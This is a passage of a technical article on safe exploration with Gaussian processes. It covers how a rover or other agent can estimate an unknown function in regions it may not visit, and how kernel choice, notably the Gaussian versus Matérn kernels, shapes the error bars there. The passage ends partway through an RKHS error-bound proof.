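# Learning an unknown function in regions an agent may not visit: what safe observations reveal about unsafe areas

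## The problem and the Gaussian-process model

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown function when measuring it in some places is dangerous. An agent, such as a robot, a control program or a physician choosing treatments, takes noisy measurements one after another. Each measurement requires visiting a place or trying a setting, which causes harm if the function's value there is below some threshold. The agent therefore measures only where it has good reason to expect safety, and uses those measurements to estimate the function everywhere else. A common tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the function at unmeasured places by assuming how strongly its values there are correlated with those at measured places.

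Let f be the unknown function and x a place, which can be a spot on a map, the settings of an engine, or a pattern of electrical stimulation. A place is safe when f(x) is at or above a threshold h. The safe region S consists of the places where the agent may take measurements, and a measurement at x returns f(x) plus random noise. Safe places can also lie outside S, since the agent may not yet have enough evidence about them. In many applications, the quantity to be learned differs from the quantity that determines safety. On a fuel-injection rig, for instance, engineers may want to learn one output while keeping the pressure below a critical level. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) allows for several safety quantities at once, each with its own threshold and model. A single function is enough to explain how the estimates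 work.

### A rover that must judge slopes it may not climb

One example is the simulated Mars rover in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016). It moves across a model of real Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. Each move takes it to one of the four neighbouring squares. The rover represents the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. On steeper slopes the simulated rover fails and may be damaged. It has to make its own decisions because the real vehicle can travel 20 metres before new instructions reach it by radio.

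The unknown function f is defined on steps between squares. It equals the height of the starting square minus the height of the destination, so a climb gives a negative value. Turchetta's team set the safety threshold at h = −0.47 metres, which corresponds to a slope of 25 degrees and leaves a margin of five degrees. A step that climbs more than 47 centimetres therefore counts as unsafe, but a descent of the same slope does not. The rover starts on fairly flat ground. One corner of the map has a hill that it cannot climb, and another has a crater that it could enter but never leave. It has to use noisy height measurements from the flat ground to judge the side of the hill and the rim of the crater before it reaches either.

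Height readings alone cannot show that a square the rover has not reached is safe, because for any finite set of readings, some terrain agrees with them all and has a cliff at that square. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the task hopeless without assumptions about f, and they make two. The first is that the agent starts with a seed set containing at least one place known to be safe. The second is that f is regular enough for similar places to have similar values. Everything the agent knows about places outside the seed set depends on the second assumption.

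### Places the agent may enter later and places it never will

Only some of the estimates for unvisited squares are ever checked. The rover will eventually drive onto some of these squares because the model's estimates for them are above the threshold. If an estimate is too high, the rover will slide or tip over. This reveals the error, and if the rover survives, the new reading corrects the model.

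Only estimates that are too high come to light this way. An estimate that is too low keeps the rover away, which delays the test and may prevent it altogether. In the simulation, the rover avoided some safe steps near the crater because the model would have needed more data to classify them with the required confidence. A long record without accidents is thus some evidence that the agent has seldom been too optimistic, but very little evidence of how often it has been too pessimistic.

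The flank of the hill is a harder case. The rover will never stand there, so it will never take a reading that could contradict the model's estimate. Turchetta and colleagues could compare the rover's estimates with the true values because they had a model of the whole terrain, which the operator of a real rover does not have. The usual check on a statistical model, holding back part of the data and predicting it from the rest, doesn't help much either, because it only tests the model in places the agent could reach. Any confidence in the estimate for the hill therefore comes from confidence in the model's assumptions.

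People may still need such estimates, for example to plan the route of a second vehicle with better wheels, or to decide whether a detour is worthwhile. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) generalize this situation by distinguishing a sample space, where the agent can measure, from a target space, where it wants predictions and which may extend beyond the sample space. They note that some uncertainty typically remains at targets outside the sample space, however many measurements the agent takes.

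### From kriging to safe exploration

Predicting values at unsampled places from correlated neighbours is older than machine learning. In geostatistics it is called kriging, a term Georges Matheron coined in 1963 in honour of D. G. Krige, a South African mining engineer. Its early purpose was to avoid bias when estimating the average ore grade of mining panels. L. S. Gandin independently developed almost the same method, which he called objective analysis. UCGIS's *Kriging Interpolation*, an entry in a reference work on geographic information science, describes the prediction as a linear combination of nearby observations. Each observation's influence depends on how close it is, how all the observations are arranged (a cluster counts for less than the same number spread out) and the pattern of spatial correlation in the data. The method is of no use if the data have no spatial correlation.

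The mining problem and the rover's problem share the same mathematics, but the geometry is usually different. A geologist leaves a spot undrilled because boreholes are expensive, and she can usually drill on every side of it. The rover has all its readings on one side of a border and needs estimates for the other side. It therefore has to extrapolate where the geologist can interpolate, and its estimates depend much more on the assumed correlation.

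Two papers from 2015 applied Gaussian processes to problems with a safety constraint. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, were motivated by machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines, which engineers want to model accurately from few measurements without driving them into a critical state. Their method uses a Gaussian process to distinguish safe regions from unsafe ones, picks measurements that are informative about the machine, and has an upper bound on the probability of failure. This line of work is called safe active learning.

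Sui and colleagues developed SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the maximum of f, rather than modelling the whole safe area as safe active learning does, without ever trying a setting where f is below the threshold. One of their applications was spinal cord therapy, in which a physician chooses stimulation patterns for implanted electrodes to help patients recover movement after an injury. Some patterns might cause severe discomfort or physical harm, but similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so the physician can start close to patterns already known to be safe and work outwards. A year later, Turchetta and colleagues extended SafeOpt to agents that have to travel, which need a safe route to and from each destination as well as a safe destination.

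### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of places follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel determine it completely. The mean function gives the expected value at each place before any data are observed, and the kernel k(x, x') gives the covariance between the values at x and x'.

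A function k of two places can serve as a kernel only if the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, for any places x₁, …, xₙ and any coefficients c₁, …, cₙ (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). This is because, in a GP, the sum is the variance of the weighted total c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ), and a variance cannot be negative.

The simplest common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called squared exponential or RBF. With d for the distance between two places and a prior variance of 1, it reads

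k(x, x') = exp(−d²/2ℓ²).

The lengthscale ℓ sets how far correlation extends. The function's values at two places one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two lengthscales and 0.01 at three. Multiplying the kernel by the prior variance allows the model to represent a quantity with a larger spread.

Functions drawn from a GP with the Gaussian kernel are infinitely differentiable, which is a great deal to assume about a hillside. The Matérn kernels have a second parameter ν that controls the smoothness. Three members of the family have short formulas:

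- ν = 1/2: exp(−d/ℓ), known as the exponential or Laplace kernel
- ν = 3/2: (1 + √3d/ℓ) exp(−√3d/ℓ)
- ν = 5/2: (1 + √5d/ℓ + 5d²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5d/ℓ)

With ν = 1/2 the functions are continuous but jagged, with no slope at any point. They become smoother as ν grows, and in the limit of infinite ν the kernel becomes the Gaussian kernel. At a distance of one lengthscale, the correlation is 0.37 for ν = 1/2 and 0.52 for ν = 5/2. Kernels also exist for inputs such as text strings, graphs and molecules, so "nearby" can mean similar in whatever respect the modeller thinks matters.

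For the rover, Turchetta and colleagues model the heights with a GP, using a Matérn kernel of ν = 5/2, a lengthscale of 14.5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres. Safety depends on differences between heights. Each difference is a linear combination of two jointly Gaussian values, so the model of the heights also gives a model of the steps. Before any data, these settings imply a correlation of about 0.996 between the heights of neighbouring squares, which are one metre apart. The height difference between them has a prior standard deviation of about 0.89 metres, and a given step has about a 30 per cent chance of climbing too steeply, which is too high for the rover to set off in any direction without measurements.

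Li and colleagues observe that users of such methods either specify the kernel's parameters before exploration begins or fit them to a small initial dataset. Turchetta's team tuned theirs because the one-metre grid left only a narrow range of settings that were safe and still explored enough. An initial dataset comes from the safe region, but the lengthscale fitted to it also governs predictions outside that region.

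### The estimate and its error bar

Suppose the agent has taken n measurements. Conditioning the GP on them gives another GP, the posterior, whose mean and variance have exact formulas. With a prior mean of zero they are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

y is the list of measured values, K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the measured places, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured place, τ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. If the prior mean is not zero, one subtracts it from the data first and adds it back to the result. Solving the system takes time proportional to n³, so as n grows, it becomes harder for an agent to update its model while moving.

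The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measured values, as in kriging. The vector k(x) gives how strongly the function's value at each measured place correlates with its value at x. The inverse matrix corrects for redundancy among the readings, so that five readings from almost the same spot do not count as five independent pieces of evidence. If the GP is the right model, no other linear combination of the readings has a smaller expected squared error.

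Far from all the data, every entry of k(x) goes to zero, so the mean and variance return to their prior values. Whether this makes the agent careful depends on the modeller's choice of prior. An agent normally treats a place as safe when the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) is at or above the threshold h, where β is the confidence multiplier. These places make up the certified set. In the rover experiment, β was √2. For a step far from any reading, the lower bound is then about −1.26 metres, well below the threshold of −0.47, so the step stays outside the certified set. But with a prior mean of 3, a prior standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0 and β = 2, the lower bound is 1 everywhere before the first measurement, so the agent may go anywhere without any evidence.

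The formula for the variance does not contain y, so if the kernel and the noise level are fixed, σ(x) depends on where the agent measured and not on the values it found. Two rovers that visit the same squares have the same error bars, even if one reads level ground and the other reads large jumps from square to square. Readings that are very improbable under the model move the mean but do not widen the error bars. They can affect σ(x) only if the agent refits the kernel's parameters to the data. If the agent keeps those parameters fixed, its error bars reflect its assumptions much more than the terrain.

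### How complex a function may be

So far f has been a random draw from the GP. Much of the theory instead treats f as a fixed function whose complexity, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), is bounded. Every kernel k has its own RKHS, which consists of weighted sums of the functions k(·, xᵢ) and the limits of such sums. If f is a finite sum Σᵢ cᵢk(·, xᵢ), its squared norm ‖f‖² is Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

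As Kanagawa and colleagues explain, the norm grows with both the size and the roughness of a function. For the Matérn kernels, the squared norm is, up to constants, the sum of the squared sizes of the function and its derivatives up to a certain order, which rises with ν. For the exponential kernel on a line, the sum includes only the function and its first derivative.

Suppose the prior variance is 1 and f has a cliff, where it drops from +1 to −1 over a distance d. The smallest norm such a function can have is √(2/(1 − k(d))). With the Gaussian kernel, this is 2.3 if the drop takes a full lengthscale, 4.1 if it takes half a lengthscale, and 20 if it takes a tenth. With the exponential kernel, a drop over a tenth of a lengthscale needs a norm of only 4.6. Assuming an upper limit B on the norm therefore limits how abruptly f can drop, including in places the agent has not seen. Observations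 from the flat side of a cliff do not reveal the norm of the whole function, because a cliff elsewhere can increase the norm without changing those observations.

The two views lead to the same estimate. The posterior mean is also the function that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖², with λ = τ²/n,

that is, the average squared misfit to the data plus a penalty on the norm. The views do differ about which functions are possible. When the function space has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the Gaussian and Matérn kernels on ordinary space, a random draw from the GP lies outside it with probability one, although under suitable conditions it belongs to a slightly larger space of slightly rougher functions. Sui and colleagues, for example, compute with the GP but prove their guarantees for a fixed function with a bounded norm. A bound on the norm and a belief that f is a typical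 draw are separate assumptions, and an error bar that is correct under one of them need not be correct under the other.

### One observation, worked through

An example with a single measurement illustrates this. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the kernel is Gaussian with ℓ = 1. The agent measures at x = 0 and reads y = 2, with a noise variance of 0.01. A point is safe if f is at least 0 there, and the agent requires the posterior mean minus two standard deviations to be at least 0. At distance d from the measurement, the formulas for the posterior mean and variance simplify to μ = 2k(d)/1.01 and σ² = 1 − k(d)²/1.01.

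| Distance from the measurement | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | μ − 2σ | In the certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | yes |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 | no |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 | no |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −1.98 | no |

The certified set ends at a distance of about 0.82. The agent may move and measure again within that limit, and new readings there can extend it. The point at distance 1 is outside the certified set, although its estimated value is well above the threshold. Under the model it is safe with a probability of 93 per cent, but a margin of two standard deviations requires nearly 98 per cent. At distance 3 the probability is 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before the agent measured anything.

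If the reading had been 1 instead of 2, every mean in the table would be half as large and every standard deviation would be the same. The lower bound at distance 0.5 would be −0.08, and the certified set would end at about 0.46. The choice of kernel matters about as much. Under an exponential kernel with the same lengthscale and the original reading of 2, the place at distance 0.5 has the figures that the table gives for distance 1, so it drops out of the certified set, which now ends at 0.34. The single reading gives no evidence about which kernel or lengthscale is right, and the table would be the same even if correlation in the real function died out much faster than ℓ = 1 implies.

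With a second reading at x = −0.5, further inside the safe region, the Gaussian kernel's estimate at x = 0.5 gives the reading at 0 a weight of 1.48 and the reading at −0.5 a weight of −0.69. The negative weight means that the model extrapolates trends, which a single reading cannot show. If the reading at −0.5 was 1.5, the values rise towards the edge, and the estimate at 0.5 is 1.92. If it was 2.5, they fall, and the estimate is 1.23. The standard deviation is 0.34 in both cases. With the rising pair, even the place at distance 1 just enters the certified set, with a lower bound of 0.06, though the agent has gone no nearer to it. The exponential kernel gives the reading at −0.5 a weight of less than 0.01, so the trend has almost no effect on its estimate.

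Measuring again at x = 0 would lower σ far less, because the first reading there was already precise. Even unlimited repetitions would lower σ at distance 1 only from 0.797 to 0.795.

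## What complete knowledge of the safe region leaves unknown outside it

Repeating a single measurement soon stops reducing the uncertainty at other places. Measuring all over the safe region helps more, but under most kernels that has a limit too. Hübotter and colleagues call this limit the irreducible uncertainty. It is the variance left at x for an agent that knows f exactly everywhere in S:

η²(x) = Var[f(x) | f on S].

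The remaining variance η²(x) is zero inside S. Outside S, no readings from S can bring σ²(x) below η²(x), however many or precise they are. Like the posterior variance, η² does not depend on the values of f, so an engineer can calculate it from the kernel and the shape of S before the agent moves. If S has finitely many places, η²(x) equals σ²(x) calculated with one noiseless reading at each place. If S is a continuous region, η²(x) is the limit of that variance as the readings fill S. Under suitable conditions, σ²(x) approaches η²(x) as the agent takes well-chosen measurements. The size of η² at a given distance from S depends on the smoothness the kernel implies for f.

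### A safe half-line

Suppose the places are points on a line and S contains every point up to 0. The place x lies a distance d beyond 0, and f has prior mean 0 and prior variance 1.

Under the exponential kernel, only the value at the border matters. Suppose the agent estimates f(d) as exp(−d/ℓ)·f(0). The covariance between f(d) and the value at a point −t inside S is exp(−(d + t)/ℓ). The covariance between the estimate and f(−t) is exp(−d/ℓ)·exp(−t/ℓ), which is the same number. The error of the estimate is therefore uncorrelated with every value in S. For jointly Gaussian quantities this means that it is independent of them, so no other reading from S can improve the estimate. The variance of the error is

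η² = 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ).

Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, f also has a slope, and an agent that knows f up to the border knows the slope there. Write a = √3·d/ℓ. Differentiating the kernel gives the covariances involving the slope f′(0):

- f′(0) has variance 3/ℓ² and is uncorrelated with f(0).
- f(d) has covariance (1 + a)exp(−a) with f(0).
- f(d) has covariance (3d/ℓ²)exp(−a) with f′(0).

The best estimate from the two border quantities is exp(−a)·[(1 + a)f(0) + d·f′(0)]. Because f(0) and f′(0) are uncorrelated, their contributions simply add up. The value removes (1 + a)²exp(−2a) from the variance and the slope removes a²exp(−2a), which leaves

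η² = 1 − exp(−2a)(1 + 2a + 2a²).

The rest of S again adds nothing to the estimate. With b = √3·t/ℓ, the covariance between the estimate and f(−t) is exp(−a − b)·[(1 + a)(1 + b) − ab]. This equals (1 + a + b)exp(−a − b), the kernel value between d and −t, so the error is uncorrelated with the value of f at every point in S.

With ν = 5/2, the curvature at the border also matters, and the same method gives η² = 1 − exp(−c)(1 + c + c²/2 + c³/6 + c⁴/24) with c = 2√5·d/ℓ. With the Gaussian kernel, derivatives of every order are informative, and together they leave no uncertainty at any distance.

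| Distance from S | Exponential | Matérn 3/2 | Matérn 5/2 | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ/10 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| ℓ/2 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| ℓ | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 2ℓ | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0 |

These figures limit how far the agent can extend its certified set before it moves and measures again. With a border value of 2, a threshold of 0 and β = 2, as in the worked example with one observation, an agent that knows f on the whole half-line can certify places up to 0.35 lengthscales away under the exponential kernel, compared with 0.34 from the single noisy reading. Under the Matérn 3/2 kernel, the limit depends on the slope of f at the border. It is 0.70 lengthscales if f is level there, 0.57 if f falls by 1.73 per lengthscale (one prior standard deviation of the slope), and 0.84 if f rises at that rate. Under the Gaussian kernel, the agent would know f exactly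 and could certify every safe place on the line.

The Mars rover's model uses a Matérn 5/2 kernel with a lengthscale of 14.5 metres. If the rover knew every height along a straight line up to its own position, the height one metre ahead would still have a standard deviation of about 4 centimetres. The standard deviation would be about 2.6 metres at 7 metres ahead and about 6.8 metres at 14.5 metres ahead. Knowing the heights on either side of the line could lower these figures, but not to zero.

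### Why the Gaussian kernel leaves no uncertainty

Kanagawa and colleagues show that, for noise-free readings, σ(x) equals the largest possible error in the estimate at x when f has RKHS norm at most 1. Extending this result to all of S makes η(x) the largest value at x of any function that is zero on S and has norm at most 1. Adding such a function to f changes nothing the agent can measure, so the agent cannot rule it out.

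The Matérn kernels allow many such functions. One example is the bump function, which equals exp(−1/(1 − r²)) at distances r below 1 from its centre and zero everywhere else. It has derivatives of every order, including at r = 1. If the bump is narrowed and placed so that it lies entirely outside S, no reading from S would reveal it.

The only function of this kind in the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel is zero. Every function in this RKHS is real analytic, which means that near each point it equals its Taylor series, the infinite sum built from its derivatives at that point. For the Gaussian kernel, the series converges to the function everywhere. By the identity theorem, an analytic function on a connected domain is zero everywhere if it is zero on any open ball, however small. Two functions in this RKHS that agree on a ball therefore agree everywhere, and η is zero whenever S contains a ball.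 This model rules out a hill that rises from ground lying exactly at the prior mean.

*Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) traces the effect to work by Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener in the 1940s on predicting the future of a random process from its past. The half-line calculation is exactly their problem if the line is time and 0 is the present. For most physical quantities, we plainly can't expect to predict the entire future perfectly from the past, but the same assumption is easier to overlook when the function describes a landscape or an engine.

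### The no-empty-ball property

*Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (Vazquez and Bect, 2007) names the no-empty-ball property, which the Gaussian kernel lacks. A kernel has this property if the noise-free posterior variance at x tends to zero exactly when the measured places come arbitrarily close to x. With any continuous kernel, the variance at x tends to zero as readings come arbitrarily close to x. The property also requires that the variance not tend to zero when some ball around x contains no readings.

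They needed the property for a proof about expected improvement, an algorithm that searches for the maximum of f by measuring where the expected gain over the best value found so far is largest. If some uncertainty remains in every ball without measurements, the algorithm cannot leave any ball empty forever, so its measurements eventually come close to every place, including the maximum. For a safe agent, a small variance at a place far from any reading can admit that place to the certified set, whereas in expected improvement it might only leave the place unexplored.

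A sufficient condition uses the kernel's spectral density φ(ω), which describes how the prior variance of f is distributed over spatial frequencies ω, from slow undulations to abrupt changes. The kernel has the property if φ falls no faster than some power of the frequency, that is, if there are constants C > 0 and r with

φ(ω)(1 + |ω|ʳ) ≥ C at all frequencies.

The Matérn kernels meet this condition, and so does the exponential kernel. The Gaussian kernel does not, because its density falls like exp(−ℓ²ω²/2).

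The proof places a smooth bump, nonzero at x, inside a ball around x that contains no observations. Up to a constant, the squared RKHS norm of a function g is the integral of |ĝ(ω)|²/φ(ω), where ĝ is the Fourier transform of g. For a smooth bump, ĝ falls faster than any negative power of the frequency, so if 1/φ grows only like a power, the integral is finite and the bump belongs to the RKHS. Every reading of the bump is zero, so the estimate at x is also zero, although the bump's true value there is not. The worst-case error and the variance at x therefore stay above a positive number. For the Gaussian kernel, 1/φ grows so fast that the integral is infinite for every bump.

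Vazquez and Bect (2009), in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, proved that the Gaussian kernel lacks the property, which the failure of one proof had left open. The posterior standard deviation at x is the distance, in the RKHS, between the function k(·, x) and the nearest weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ) at the measured places. Suppose the measured places fill a ball. If the weighted sums could not come arbitrarily close to every function in the RKHS, some nonzero function would be orthogonal to all of them. That function would be zero at every measured place, hence on the ball, and hence everywhere, which is a contradiction. The posterior standard deviation therefore tends to zero at every x, including places far outside the ball.

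Vazquez and Bect considered finding a necessary and sufficient condition an open problem. Karvonen and Oates come closer to one. They prove that the variance vanishes everywhere if φ falls exponentially or faster and the readings fill some ball. This covers the Gaussian kernel and the inverse quadratic kernel, 1/(1 + d²/ℓ²). They also introduce Gevrey kernels, whose density falls like exp(−ρ|ω|^α) with α between 0 and 1. Functions drawn with a Gevrey kernel have derivatives of every order, yet the variance stays positive at any point inside a ball that contains no readings. The variance therefore vanishes because of analyticity, not infinite differentiability alone.

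For the Matérn kernels, the variance at a small distance δ from the nearest reading is at least a constant times δ^(2ν), however many readings the agent takes. The half-line formulas have the same powers close to the border, where η² is about 2d/ℓ for the exponential kernel and 6.9(d/ℓ)³ for Matérn 3/2. The agent therefore knows much more about the first few steps beyond S when ν is larger, but the table shows little difference between the Matérn kernels two lengthscales from the border.

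### How fast the variance vanishes

Karvonen and Oates also show how few noise-free readings the Gaussian kernel needs. On an interval of length L, any n readings at different places give

σ²(x) ≤ 2(2L²/ℓ²)ⁿ/n!

at every x in the interval. The positions of the readings do not appear in the formula. If the interval is one lengthscale long, ten readings bring the variance below 0.0006 everywhere, even if all ten lie in the first hundredth of it. On an interval of two lengthscales the bound is still useless at 20 readings, where it is 0.95, but at 30 it is below 0.00001.

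The proof compares the GP estimate with a polynomial drawn through the n readings. The polynomial's error at x is the nth derivative of f at some point of the interval, divided by n! and multiplied by the distances from x to all the readings. For a function of norm 1 in the Gaussian RKHS, the nth derivative cannot exceed √((2n)!/(2ⁿn!))/ℓⁿ. This bound grows more slowly than n!, so the polynomial's error tends to zero as n increases. The GP's worst-case error is never larger than the polynomial's, because the GP weights the readings to minimise worst-case error.

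In several dimensions, they prove a similar bound for readings whose locations include a rectangular grid, with n replaced by the number of grid points per side. They illustrate it on a square four units wide, with ℓ = 2 and readings only in a one-unit square at one corner. Under the exponential and Matérn 3/2 kernels, the variance rises quickly away from that corner. Under the Gaussian kernel, it is practically zero throughout another one-unit square that has no readings. Without a grid, the variance still tends to zero if the readings fill some open region, but the theorem gives no rate.

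There is an exception in two or more dimensions. If all the measured places lie where some polynomial is zero, for instance on a straight line or a circle, the variance at each place off that curve stays above a positive number, even under the Gaussian kernel. This happens because the polynomial times exp(−|x|²/2ℓ²) belongs to the RKHS and is zero at every measured place, so no reading can detect it.

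A rover confined to a straight road is an example. The Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor along the road and one factor across it, and complete knowledge of f on the road leaves

η² = 1 − exp(−y²/ℓ²)

at a distance y to the side. That is 0.22 at half a lengthscale and 0.63 at a full one. Several roads leave some uncertainty too, because the product of their polynomials is again a polynomial. Once the rover may measure anywhere on a strip of ground, however narrow, η² drops to zero everywhere.

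Any finite set of places also lies on the zero set of a polynomial, so η² is always positive under the Gaussian kernel on a grid like the rover's, though it may be too small to matter. For n noise-free readings at a regular spacing s on a line, the variance one spacing beyond the last reading is the product of the factors 1 − exp(−i·s²/ℓ²) for i = 1, …, n. As n grows, this variance approaches 0.50 if the spacing is one lengthscale and 0.007 if it is half a lengthscale. Under the exponential kernel, the variances at these two distances are 0.86 and 0.63, and a single noise-free reading is enough to reach these values.

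Fitting the lengthscale to the data does not solve the problem. Karvonen and Oates consider shrinking ℓ as readings accumulate, so that the variance in the sampled area falls at the moderate rate of a Matérn kernel, but the variance then falls at the same rate in places without readings. A lengthscale that varies by location could avoid this, but it brings the difficulties of a more complicated model.

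### Nearly singular matrices

Computing the estimate requires solving a system of equations with the kernel matrix K. The matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, limits how much the solution can magnify rounding errors. In double-precision arithmetic, a program can handle a condition number of up to about 10¹⁶ without losing significant precision.

Karvonen and Oates connect this numerical problem with the vanishing variance. If the prior variance is 1 and there is no noise, adding a reading at x makes the matrix's condition number at least 1/σ²(x), where σ²(x) is the variance at x before that reading. When the earlier readings almost determine the new one, its row in the matrix is almost a linear combination of the other rows. For example, ten noise-free readings spaced a tenth of a lengthscale apart leave a variance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at the next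 point in the sequence, and adding a reading there raises the condition number above 3 × 10¹³.

In one of their calculations, with ℓ = 2 and evenly spaced readings on an interval of length 1, the Gaussian kernel's condition number passed the limit of 10¹⁶ at eight readings. With 21 readings, it was at least 1.28 × 10²⁴. The Matérn kernels they tested had far smaller condition numbers.

Software usually deals with this by adding a small constant, called a nugget, to the diagonal of K. The default is 10⁻⁸ in GPy and 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch. Adding a nugget is mathematically equivalent to assuming noise in the readings. Karvonen and Oates object that someone who had little reason to choose the Gaussian kernel then has to alter the model to make it computable, when a rougher kernel would have avoided most of the difficulty.

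Numerical trouble is much less likely for agents with real sensors, because their models already include noise. With a prior variance of 1 and n readings, noise of variance τ² keeps the condition number below (n + τ²)/τ². For the rover's prior spread and its noise of 7.5 centimetres, the condition number would stay below 2 × 10⁷ even with a thousand readings.

### What noise and finite data do

Noise also weakens the apparent knowledge at a distance. For given readings, the posterior variance is the smallest value, over all choices of weights wᵢ, of

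(worst-case error at x)² + τ² Σ wᵢ²,

where the worst case is again over functions of norm at most 1. Reaching far outside S with the Gaussian kernel requires large weights of alternating sign, because the estimate has to reconstruct high derivatives from differences between nearby readings. The second term makes such weights expensive.

In the example with ten readings a tenth of a lengthscale apart, the largest weight is about 217. If each reading had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, these weights would add an error with a standard deviation of 37 to the estimate, although f has a prior standard deviation of only 1. Reducing that error to 0.01 with the same weights would take about 14 million repetitions at each of the ten places. The GP therefore uses smaller weights, which leaves more uncertainty.

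Even the slope is hard to measure at short range. Two readings a tenth of a lengthscale apart, with the same noise, give a slope estimate with an error of about 1.4 per lengthscale, nearly as large as the slope's prior standard deviation of 1.7 under the Matérn 3/2 kernel. The agent can improve the estimate by taking readings further apart or repeating them many times. Each higher derivative needs wider spacing and more repetitions.

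The exponential kernel loses little to noise because it uses no derivatives. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, give a bound that makes the comparison easy. For a kernel that depends only on distance and decreases with it, and a prior variance of 1, m readings within a distance ρ of x guarantee

σ²(x) ≤ 1 − k(ρ)²/(1 + τ²/m).

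With one reading at the border and a noise variance of 0.01, the exponential kernel has a variance of 0.866 one lengthscale away, of which 0.865 is irreducible. For the Gaussian kernel at the same distance, η² is zero, but the bound falls only to 0.63 however large m becomes. Any reduction below 0.63 has to come from how f changes between readings, which the bound ignores.

Lederer and colleagues also prove that the variance at x tends to zero if the number of readings near x grows without limit while their distance from x shrinks to zero. This holds for any kernel with a mild continuity condition, but it requires the agent to approach x. Under the Gaussian kernel, the variance at a distant x tends to zero even when the readings are noisy, as long as they fill some open region. The theorem that shows this gives no rate of convergence, and its proof relies on averaging out the noise over more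 and more readings near each point it uses. For any given number of noisy readings, the variance is close to its prior value more than a few lengthscales from them.

A few noisy readings are thus unlikely to make an agent certain of the whole map. Karvonen and Oates call the Gaussian kernel far less dangerous with noise than without. The remaining danger is closer to the border, where the model can still use a slope or a curvature despite the noise. The error bars there can be too narrow if the real function changes more abruptly than the kernel allows, and an expanding agent enters those places next.

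### The case for the Gaussian kernel

If f is as smooth as the Gaussian kernel assumes, a rougher kernel wastes information. In the half-line example, an agent with the exponential kernel stops at 0.35 lengthscales even if f is safe far beyond that. It has to advance in small steps with many more measurements, and it may never cross a gap that a smoother model could bridge correctly.

The Gaussian kernel is also practical to use. It has a simple formula, its derivatives are easy to calculate, and it splits into a product over the input dimensions, as in the road example. Users also don't have to choose ν, which is difficult to estimate from finite data. Karvonen and Oates acknowledge ample evidence that the kernel often works well, but they object to using it by default, as the popular packages GPy and scikit-learn do, without strong prior reasons to believe that f is extremely smooth. For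 users without such reasons, they suggest a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2, much as the statistician Michael Stein did in 1999.

Physics sometimes gives a reason to assume that the unknown function is analytic. For example, the steady temperature inside a uniform solid without internal heat sources is an analytic function of position. But analyticity does not fully justify the Gaussian kernel, because its RKHS contains only functions whose Taylor series converge everywhere. Although the function 1/(1 + x²) is analytic on the whole real line, its Taylor series around 0 converges only for |x| < 1, so it is not in the Gaussian RKHS. The temperature in a solid can behave the same way near a heat source just outside it.

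For functions that are infinitely smooth but not known to be this regular, Karvonen and Oates suggest Gevrey kernels or inverse multiquadrics, a family that includes the inverse quadratic kernel. They compared one kernel of each kind with the Gaussian, using four readings in the first half of an interval. Both gave much larger variances than the Gaussian in the half without readings. With enough readings, the inverse quadratic kernel's variance there would also fall to zero because the kernel is analytic, but it would fall more slowly than the Gaussian's.

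## When the error bars hold at places never visited

The posterior standard deviation σ(x) depends only on the model and the measured places. An agent that declares an unvisited place safe relies on a further claim about the true function:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x).

This inequality has a short proof when the readings are noise-free. The proof assumes that f belongs to the kernel's RKHS with norm at most B, and it applies equally to every x, whether or not the agent has been nearby.

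### The proof without noise

Functions in an RKHS have the reproducing property, which means that the value of f at x equals its inner product with the function k(·, x):

f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩.

The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings, μ(x) = Σ wᵢf(xᵢ). Applying the property to each value and subtracting gives

f(x) − μ(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ)⟩.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so

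|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − Σ wᵢk(·, xᵢ)‖.

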